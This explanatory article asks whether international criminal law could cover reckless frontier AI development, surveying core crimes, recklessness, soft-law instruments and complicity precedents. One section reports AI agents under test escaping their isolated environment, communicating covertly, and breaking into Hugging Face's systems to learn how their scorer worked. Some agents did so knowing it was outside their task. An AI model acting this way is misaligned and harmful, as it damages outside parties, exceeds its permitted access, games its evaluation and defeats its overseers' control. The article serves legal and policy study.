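# Criminal liability under international law for reckless AI development

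## What makes conduct an international crime, and what reckless AI development means

International criminal law is the set of rules that can hold individuals, and not only governments, responsible for conduct that states regard as everyone's concern, such as genocide. Those rules do not mention reckless AI development. No treaty makes it a crime, and no international court has tried anyone for building a dangerous AI system. Whether the law could or should cover such conduct became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when AI systems being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another firm's computers. The question mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them.

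There are four broad views on criminal liability for reckless AI development. Some hold that existing international crimes already cover the conduct of certain developers, while others want a new international crime. A more modest proposal is a treaty in which states agree to punish the conduct in their own courts. Others think criminal law is the wrong tool. A few legal distinctions make the disagreement easier to follow.

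### Who answers for a breach

"Breaking international law" most often means that a state has broken a rule that binds it. The state itself must then stop the breach and repair the damage. For example, if a government lets a factory poison a shared river, in breach of a treaty with its neighbour, the neighbour may claim compensation, but no minister goes to prison under international law.

A person can be prosecuted for a treaty crime, but in a national court. The treaties that define these crimes, called suppression conventions, require states to make certain conduct a crime under their own law, and either to prosecute the suspects they find or to hand them over to a state that will. Aircraft hijacking is the standard example. A hijacker is tried in an ordinary court under a national statute, and if the country never passed that statute, there may be nothing to charge him with.

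The core international crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A person who commits one is criminally liable directly under international law, even if domestic law allowed the conduct, and an international court with jurisdiction can try them.

One event can involve both a state's breach of international law and a person's crime. A country that invades its neighbour owes reparation, and the leader who planned the invasion may face a charge of aggression. But seriousness alone does not make a state's breach a person's crime, and a private company's dangerous conduct may not put any state in breach. Pearce notes in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that the analogy between AI and prohibited weapons weakens here, because weapons treaties bind governments, whereas private companies and their researchers are likely to do most of the AI development.

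### The court and its four crimes

Courts that try individuals for core crimes are few and fairly recent. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, proposals for an international court go back to the mid-nineteenth century, but none succeeded until the Nuremberg court tried the Nazi leaders after the Second World War. A tribunal in Tokyo tried Japanese leaders, and in the 1990s the United Nations set up temporary tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda. None of these courts' founding documents contained a general rule on the state of mind the prosecution had to prove. The Rome Statute, a treaty that states adopted in July 1998, supplied one and created a permanent court in The Hague, the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC tries only human beings, so it could never convict OpenAI, though in principle it could convict someone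 who works there. It takes a case only where the state concerned is unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely, a rule that lawyers call complementarity.

The consolidated text of the treaty, as the International Criminal Court (2021) publishes it, lists the four core crimes and defines each at length. In plain words:

- Genocide is killing or otherwise attacking members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group with intent to destroy the group, wholly or in part.
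- Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement and torture that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, when the person knows of the attack.
- War crimes are serious violations of the laws of armed conflict, such as deliberately attacking civilians.
- Aggression is the planning or waging, by someone who controls a state's political or military action, of a use of armed force that plainly violates the UN Charter.

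None of the crimes listed in the Rome Statute is about the careless handling of a dangerous technology. Article 22 requires judges to read each definition strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy, and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. A prosecutor therefore cannot argue that an uncontrolled AI system should count as a chemical weapon because it resembles one. The same article leaves room for conduct to be criminal under international law outside the Statute, so the Statute's omission of such carelessness does not settle the matter for every court.

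### What a prosecutor has to prove

Suppose that during a war a colonel orders his artillery to shell a village market that he knows is full of civilians. The *conduct* is the attack on the market. The *mental element* is his intent to hit civilians. The *contextual element* is the circumstance that turns an ordinary offence into an international one, here the armed conflict. Without the war, the same shelling would be mass murder under national law. To prove a crime against humanity, the prosecution would need to show a wider attack on civilians instead of an armed conflict.

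The colonel did not fire any weapon himself, so the charge also needs a *mode of liability*, which is the legal basis for holding him responsible for the crime. In his case, the basis is that he ordered it. A person can also be liable for committing a crime, inducing it, assisting it, contributing to a group's common criminal purpose, or failing as a superior to prevent it. Finally, the court needs *jurisdiction*. The ICC can usually act only if the crime took place on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, or if the accused is a national of one.

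If any of these parts is missing, the case fails, however bad the outcome was. The case against the colonel is easy to make because he is close to the deaths and wanted them. An AI developer is usually several steps removed from any harm and doesn't want it, which makes the mode of liability, and above all the mental element, harder to establish. The Statute ordinarily requires "intent and knowledge", and whether recklessness can ever meet that standard is contested.

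### Recklessness, negligence and intent

Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk of harm without wanting the harm. For example, a man who drives home after six drinks is reckless if he knows he may hit somebody, even though he doesn't want to hurt anyone. The economist Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, applied the drunk-driving comparison to the heads of AI companies.

A driver who steers at a man he hates acts with intent. A sober driver who has not had his brakes checked in ten years, and never considers that they might fail, is negligent, because a careful owner would have thought of it. Unlike the negligent driver, a reckless driver saw the danger, so a charge of recklessness depends on evidence of what a particular person actually knew.

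The risk must also be unjustified. An ambulance driver who runs a red light takes a known risk, but nobody calls her reckless if the patient is dying and she slows at the junction. AI companies can make a similar argument, since they run some hazardous tests to learn what protections a model will need before public release. Whether that justifies the risk depends on how large the risk was and what precautions the company took.

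In most countries, drunk driving is also an endangerment offence, meaning it is complete once the danger exists. The driver commits it even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, has applied these distinctions to AI. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* recounts two of its examples. In the first, an autonomous robot injures a child despite extensive safety precautions. The injury was foreseeable, but the developer may not even be negligent, because it took every reasonable care. In the second, an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee's knowledge, and the company may escape criminal liability because nobody can show that it had the required knowledge or recklessness. The Commission thinks such gaps in liability matter only if they are unacceptable given the purposes of civil and criminal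 liability, so a gap alone does not prove that the law must change.

Legal experts who spoke to the press in the autumn of 2026 made a similar distinction. In The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, they considered responsibility clear where executives understood the risks their models posed, and much less clear for claims that depend on human intent and knowledge.

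### Where development can go wrong

"Reckless development" is a loose phrase, because building an AI system involves many acts by different people. A company can be reckless in *training* if it keeps making a model more capable after signs that it cannot control the result. It can be reckless in *testing* if it turns off a model's protections and runs it somewhere it might escape from. Most people think first of *release* to the public after serious internal warnings. *Supply* to a particular customer differs from public release because the developer may know a great deal about what that customer does. *Weak security* can let thieves or a hostile state copy a model that the developer would never have given them.

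Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed tracing responsibility through five layers of human choice. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* lists them as the objective that developers choose, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and continuing care afterwards. The scheme helps identify the person who made a decision, which a criminal charge always requires. However, that account does not list testing as a separate layer, and the trouble of 2026 occurred during testing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) states that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models during testing and development as well as in service.

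### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an isolated environment with some safeguards deliberately turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet from 8 July onwards. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers' worker processes, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It reported no effect on its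 own customers' data.

The scale of the attack was new. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Its apparent purpose was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, so the finer details should be treated with some caution.

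The weeks before the attack, which OpenAI's own report describes, matter more for recklessness. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service; the company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI maintains that the leaders handling the July problem did not understand the significance of the message board. If so, different people knew about different warning signs, and it is uncertain whether any one of them saw a serious risk to outsiders and accepted it. METR cannot resolve this because its remit did not cover OpenAI's handling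 of the incident.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement addresses intent but leaves open whether OpenAI was reckless. Ordinary hacking law also fits the case poorly. Les Leopold observes in Common Dreams that the main United States computer-crime statute prohibits intentional or knowing access without authorisation, and that nobody can prosecute software.

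California responded by filing a civil lawsuit on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing models "it knew to be dangerous". A criminal prosecutor would have to separate these claims, because foreseeability is associated with negligence and knowledge with recklessness. No court has tested the allegations. In a statement published in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

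### Four test cases

The Hugging Face incident is only one pattern, and a mild one. Four simplified cases cover a wider range of harm and knowledge.

In **case A**, AI agents under test break into the systems of outside companies, and nobody is injured. The Hugging Face incident broadly fits this description. Mondaq (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. The cause was apparently a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the models with internet access, so human fault can vary a good deal even within case A.

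**Case B.** A developer keeps supplying a model to an armed force that it knows is committing atrocities. The developer need not share the force's aims and may only want the contract. Lawyers are already discussing cases like this. *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, discusses whether companies that provide AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute.

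**Case C.** A company releases a model despite internal warnings, and a group uses it to kill thousands of people. Nobody at the company wanted the deaths. No such catastrophe has occurred, but the company's conduct resembles a real allegation. In a civil suit, Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*, Associated Press).

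**Case D.** A laboratory continues a training run that its leaders think carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and no harm has occurred yet. Pearce cites similar estimates for AI as a whole. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance that AI ends humanity within a century, and reports that most experts in one survey put the probability of extinction from AI at 10% or more. Case D assigns the entire risk to a single run and assumes that the laboratory's own leaders believe it. Some legislators want to stop such work before any harm occurs. A bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026 would prohibit the development of superintelligence, broadly AI that would far exceed human ability in most fields. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in the United States.

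## What the G7, OECD and other AI instruments require, and what follows a breach

A ban on superintelligence would be new law, but governments and AI companies have already agreed on a good deal about how developers should behave. Some of what they agreed describes the four test cases quite closely. Most of these agreements are soft law, meaning standards that are not legally binding. The binding instruments mostly put duties on governments or expose companies to fines. None of these instruments contains a prison term, though some legislators now propose them.

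### The OECD principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. The OECD is a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. Its council can pass Decisions, which bind members, or Recommendations, which do not. A government that adheres to a Recommendation makes a political commitment, and other members can expect only that it will do its best to comply.

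Two of the Recommendation's five principles matter here. Under the principle on robustness, AI systems should be safe throughout their lives, so that even foreseeable misuse does not create "unreasonable" risks. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. Under the principle on accountability, those who build or run AI should answer for its proper functioning, keep a record of their decisions, and manage risk at every phase of its life. Those phases include testing, so the Recommendation covers case A, in which agents under test break into outside companies.

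A developer can fall short of these principles without being reckless, because "foreseeable" and "unreasonable" are terms used to define negligence. The Recommendation does not create a body to hear complaints against companies. An OECD committee must report on the Recommendation's implementation within five years of its latest revision, and at least every ten years after that.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

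The G7, a group of seven large democracies, went into more detail under Japan's presidency. Its *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October, welcomed two documents for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains eleven principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns them into actions and adds practical detail. The code's opening paragraph describes it as "voluntary guidance".

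Several of the actions deal with watermarks, technical standards, personal data and the like. Four bear directly on reckless development:

- Developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, partly through independent outside testing. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several points in development. The dangers to look for include offensive hacking ability, help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that copy themselves.
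- After release, developers should watch for misuse and act on what they find.
- They should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies and, where appropriate, with public authorities.
- They should protect model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, against theft by outsiders and by their own staff.

The instruction to test in secure environments applies closely to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents reached the public internet. More broadly, under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The G7 calls doing so "not acceptable". On any sensible reading, a laboratory whose leaders see a 10% chance of human extinction in their own training run, as in case D, would breach this limit.

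Case C, the release of a model that a group then uses to kill thousands, is less clear because the wording of the two Hiroshima documents differs. Under the principles, companies should not build or release AI in a way that would "enable criminal misuse". The code uses "promote" instead of "enable". The company in case C enabled the killings but hardly promoted them. Both texts also rule out systems that "facilitate terrorism", which might cover the company anyway. Such loose drafting is acceptable in voluntary guidance but not in a criminal court, which would have to give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

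The G7 governments also direct companies to the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older code on business conduct. Governments that follow those guidelines run national contact points, offices that hear complaints about companies and offer mediation. This process, the closest the Hiroshima texts come to a complaints procedure, can end in a published statement but not a conviction.

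### Who reports, and whether anyone checks

The G7 promised in 2023 to propose ways of monitoring the code. The following year, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor how participating organisations voluntarily applied it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The result, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, opened on 7 February 2025. Companies answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers.

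The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the nineteen organisations that took part in the first round. They include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, and announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By 19 November 2026 the OECD register held 60 reports, including repeat reports from the same organisation. None was under the name of Meta or xAI, two of the larger American developers, or of the French developer Mistral, which had pledged to report.

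Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials confirm that the organisation submitting a report comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess whether its answers are true. The organisation itself attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

The only penalty in those rules is removal from the web page. A company can be removed if it misses its annual report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts out of line with what it reported. Officials who do not examine a report's substance will learn that a company has acted out of line with it only when a journalist, a rival or a prosecutor finds out. OpenAI reported in April 2025 and October 2026, before and after the Hugging Face incident, and both reports were on the register in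 November.

### Promises in Seoul and Washington

The Hiroshima texts come from governments, but sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, made their own promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, they promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI among the signatories, so the companies missing from the OECD register had made promises elsewhere. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

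The Seoul promise applies to development as well as release, so it covers case D more directly than almost anything else developers have signed. Its weak point is the word "sufficiently". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* notes that the signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks, so each company has a large say in deciding when a danger counts as intolerable and when it has done enough about it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the commitments as a private-sector document that has not been enacted, in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

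President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee it. An external auditor would go beyond anything in the OECD's reporting scheme. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

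### What binding law adds

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that join must ensure that AI use respects those values and must have procedures for assessing its risks. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. Each state may either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies acting on their own account or address the risks from those companies through other suitable measures. The convention creates no crimes, but its parties review one another's progress at a conference.

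The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, regardless of its intended use. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum rises to 7% for prohibited practices such as social scoring, but these do not include reckless development.

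American states have passed similar laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes comparable duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

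The two European instruments cover less than the voluntary codes in some respects. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. That exemption may not fully protect a company that later sells the model, because providers of the most capable models are also expected under the Act to manage risk throughout a model's life. The Framework Convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A company in case A or D could raise these exemptions in its defence, whereas the Hiroshima code covers design and testing with no such exemption. Case B, the supply of a model to an armed force that is committing atrocities, may fall outside both European instruments, because the convention does not apply to national defence and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively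 for military purposes.

| Instrument | Addressed to | Main duty | Who monitors | Sanction | Can an individual be punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments and everyone active in AI | Keep systems safe, keep records, manage risk | An OECD committee, which reviews the Recommendation as a whole | None | No |
| Hiroshima code | Organisations building advanced AI | Test securely, reduce risks, share information on incidents | The OECD publishes companies' own reports unverified | Removal from a web page | No |
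| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | Mainly the companies themselves | None | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | The auditor and a presidential appointee | None in law | No |
| Framework Convention | States that ratify | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Conference of the parties | None of a criminal kind | No |
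| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Providers | Test, reduce systemic risk, report incidents | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Only by a fine, if the individual is the provider |
| California and New York laws | Large developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State authorities | Civil penalties | No |

### Why a breach leads to no trial

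Suppose a company breaches the Hiroshima code by running a dangerous hacking test in an environment it knows is insecure. A prosecutor would first need a binding duty, and the code creates none. A parliament could create one by writing the code into law. The EU did roughly this for the most capable models, but a breach leads to a fine because the AI Act imposes duties on providers without defining a criminal offence.

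If the parliament then makes the breach an offence, it still has to decide who commits it. The duties in all these instruments fall on "organisations", "providers" or "developers", while in the Hugging Face case several people made the decisions that mattered. A court must also have jurisdiction. A national court could try an offence under national law, but the ICC could act only if the same facts also amounted to a core crime.

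A country can fill one of these gaps and leave the others open. Tougher EU fines would not put any individual on trial, and giving the ICC more judges or money would not help with a breach of the Hiroshima code.

### Why governments chose soft law

Speed was one reason for using these instruments instead of treaties. In 2023, an OECD committee approved a new draft definition of "AI system" on 16 October, and the OECD council adopted it on 8 November. Treaties are rarely agreed that quickly. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on an international law blog, argues for a treaty-based AI organisation, but concedes that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took many years to conclude and that members with different interests often reach deadlock.

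The large powers also want different rules. The European Union has one broad statute, the United States has a patchwork of state laws and voluntary promises, and China regulates sector by sector. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, the law professor Lee (2026) thinks that comprehensive global rules are hard to reach in a divided world and could take years even if governments eventually agree. He thinks emergency arrangements, such as the hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, may be the most that is possible for now.

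Even people who want a treaty disagree about what it should restrict. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some experts would revise the threshold every couple of months, since better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. A voluntary code can omit a threshold, but a criminal offence that depended on one would need it fixed in advance so that developers knew what the law forbade.

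Competition also discourages governments from binding their own companies. A government may worry that rivals abroad will overtake them, and companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers treat this pressure as a reason for international agreement, because without one each state is tempted to neglect safety. The same pressure makes an agreement difficult to reach.

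The best argument for soft law is that it can change behaviour without sanctions. The usual example is civil aviation, where, according to Völkerrechtsblog, states came to apply the International Civil Aviation Organization's safety standards almost universally. A state that departs from a standard must notify the organisation, and other states can see the departure, which gives it a reason to comply. Voluntary promises can also reach companies that no treaty yet covers, such as the Chinese and Emirati companies that signed in Seoul. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the Hiroshima package a promising sign that countries are converging on responsible development.

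The Hiroshima scheme is weaker than the aviation system, though. Airlines fly under a binding treaty that obliges a state to disclose where it departs from the standards. A developer that dislikes the Hiroshima code can stay off the register and explain nothing. Many of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues reviewed consider the existing initiatives insufficient because AI development faces less oversight than other work of comparable danger. It is fair to judge the code as a stopgap, since the G7 governments called on companies to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

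### The Council of Europe's look at criminal law

In 2020 the Council of Europe's committee on crime problems published a feasibility study on an instrument on AI and criminal law. The study concentrated on automated driving, where it is unclear whom to prosecute when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian and the person in the driving seat has done nothing wrong.

The Framework Convention of 2024 grew out of an earlier study by the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study, which found existing rules inadequate to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and called for a new legal framework. The states that negotiated the convention created that framework without including criminal offences.

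A treaty built around self-driving cars would have answered only part of this question. A fatal crash has a victim, a place and a known vehicle, and national courts have long experience of dangerous driving, whereas Case D has none of these. The study is evidence that governments were willing to discuss criminal liability for AI, but weaker evidence that they were close to agreeing on it for frontier developers.

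### When a government fails to prevent harm

States have their own duty, older than any AI instrument, not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court ordered Albania to pay compensation, but it had no power to convict anyone.

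Under this standard, which lawyers call due diligence, a government must take reasonable measures against serious cross-border harm but does not guarantee that none will occur. International judges have since added that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. If agents escaped from a laboratory in California and shut down hospitals in Norway, Norway could ask what the United States had known about such tests and what it had done to control them. After the summer of 2026, no government with a major AI developer in its territory could easily say that the danger was unknown.

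It is less certain that the duty applies to software. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm concern activities with physical consequences. In 2015, a UN expert group included a similar rule for cyberspace among its voluntary norms, and governments still disagree about whether that rule binds them.

Human rights law may provide a firmer basis. The German law professor Silja Vöneky argues in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that states must protect the right to life as well as respect it, and so must use regulation to reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear. Unlike most rules on compensation, her argument would apply to case D before any harm occurred.

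Even a clear breach of due diligence is not a crime, because the duty belongs to the state. The International Law Commission once proposed a category of state crimes for the gravest breaches, but dropped the term from its final articles on state responsibility in 2001. A minister who neglects to regulate AI laboratories does not commit an offence under international law by that neglect alone.

### How soft law could still matter in court

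A voluntary code cannot be the basis of a charge, but it can be used as evidence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already influence American negligence cases, because judges ask what a reasonable company would have done. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none at the time, but the court reasoned that a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By that reasoning, a developer could not defend itself simply by showing that every laboratory tests its models the same way.

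The tugboat case was a civil one about what the owner ought to have done. A criminal prosecutor who alleges recklessness has to prove two further things, and soft law helps more with one than the other. The first is that the risk was unjustified. A code helps to prove this because it shows which precautions developers and governments already regarded as normal. If a company tested hacking agents outside a secure environment, the Hiroshima code is some evidence that secure testing was a well-known and practicable precaution. A company that followed the code carefully could cite it in its defence.

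The other is that the accused personally knew of the risk. A company's own safety framework is likely to be better evidence of this than any international text. A manager who received a report of a warning sign named in the framework and carried on will struggle to claim ignorance. OpenAI's signature in Seoul shows that somebody at the company knew in 2024 that frontier models could be dangerous, but not that the staff who handled the alarm on 27 June 2026 understood what it meant.

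Companies could respond by writing vaguer frameworks or by keeping bad news from reaching the top. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry habitually and strategically overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while its formal procedures continued. A leader shielded in this way is hard to convict of recklessness. The OECD's principle on traceability is therefore useful to a prosecutor, because a company that follows it keeps a record of who made each decision during development.

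## The view that existing international crimes already reach some AI developers

Some lawyers think that the worst conduct by AI developers needs no new law because existing international crimes already cover it. They argue that someone who knowingly supplies the means for an atrocity is an accomplice to it, whether the means are rifles, poison or software. A voluntary code carries no prison sentence, but a developer who ignores one may also be taking part in such a crime. These lawyers do not claim that every reckless laboratory commits an international crime.

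In *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Hassan and Osman conclude that the Rome Statute already provides a solution for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. They think that people who provide such weapons are "highly likely" to be criminally responsible under Article 25(3)(c), the rule on assisting a crime.

The ICC prosecutor has moved partway towards this view. In December 2025 the prosecutor's office published a policy on crimes that people commit or assist through computers. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* interprets the policy as showing that the Rome Statute is technology-neutral. GMA Network quotes the office as ready to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators" of such crimes. According to the American Society of International Law, the office recognises in the policy that AI could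 help people commit them. The policy does not bind the judges, but it indicates which cases the office might bring.

If existing crimes cover the conduct, prosecutors can also use them now, and defendants cannot complain that they had no notice of the law. States might spend a decade negotiating a new crime, which could apply only to conduct after its adoption.

### Suppliers whom courts have convicted

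In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm that supplied Zyklon B, a cyanide gas, to concentration camps including Auschwitz. Zyklon B was an ordinary product for killing lice, and the defendants said they believed the SS was using it for that. But a former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report by the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch. According to the bookkeeper, the report described army officers asking Tesch about killing Jews with gas, and Tesch suggesting the method his firm used on vermin.

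The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the British hanged both men. The court acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, after its legal adviser said that knowledge alone would not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or stop the deliveries. An engineer at an AI company who knows what a customer is doing but has no say over the contract could rely on the same reasoning.

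Two years later, an American tribunal at Nuremberg reached the opposite result in a case about the same gas, mainly because the evidence was different. Several directors of the chemicals company IG Farben sat on the supervisory board of the firm that controlled the sale of Zyklon B. The judges accepted that the SS had used the gas for mass murder, but they were not convinced that the directors knew. They thought the large deliveries to the camps proved little, because overcrowded camps needed insecticide.

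The American tribunals convicted many industrialists, though mostly for what their own companies had done. They found 13 of the 23 IG Farben defendants guilty of plunder or slave labour, and 11 of the 12 defendants from the steel and arms maker Krupp guilty on similar charges. The conviction of Friedrich Flick, another steel magnate, is closer to a supplier's, because he was sentenced to seven years partly for giving money to the SS. The judges thought it did not matter whether the SS had spent the money on salaries or on lethal gas. *Of Code and Consequence*, an article on AI and incitement to genocide, reports the argument that the Zyklon B case shows how courts can punish leading industrialists for what their companies do.

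A more recent case involved a product that, like AI models, has many innocent uses. In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in the textile industry and to make mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against Iraq's own Kurds. A Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005, and after two appeals his sentence was sixteen and a half years. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds as a group.

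These cases show that a supplier can be guilty without sharing the customer's aims, and that a product's innocent use is no defence if the supplier knew of the criminal one. They are weaker authority for anything else, because each supplier had an identifiable customer and human beings committed the crimes. No court in these cases convicted anyone for selling a dangerous product to the public or for running a dangerous experiment, and none applied the Rome Statute.

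### Whether there is a crime to assist

An accomplice can be guilty only if somebody commits or attempts a crime. A developer is very unlikely to be liable for two of the four core crimes.

Only someone in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can be guilty of aggression, and the head of an AI company ordinarily is not. Charging him as an accomplice would not avoid this requirement, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute applies it to everyone who takes part in the crime. The Nuremberg tribunals likewise acquitted the Krupp and IG Farben defendants of waging aggressive war. If a state used a developer's agents to attack a neighbour, the state's leaders would face the charge.

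Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group. A laboratory that endangers everybody has not singled out a group, so even a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would not be genocide without that intent. But Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that an accomplice need not share the killers' special intent, as long as he is aware of it. A developer who supplied an army knowing that it meant to destroy a people could therefore be complicit in genocide, though van Anraat's acquittal shows how hard that awareness is to prove.

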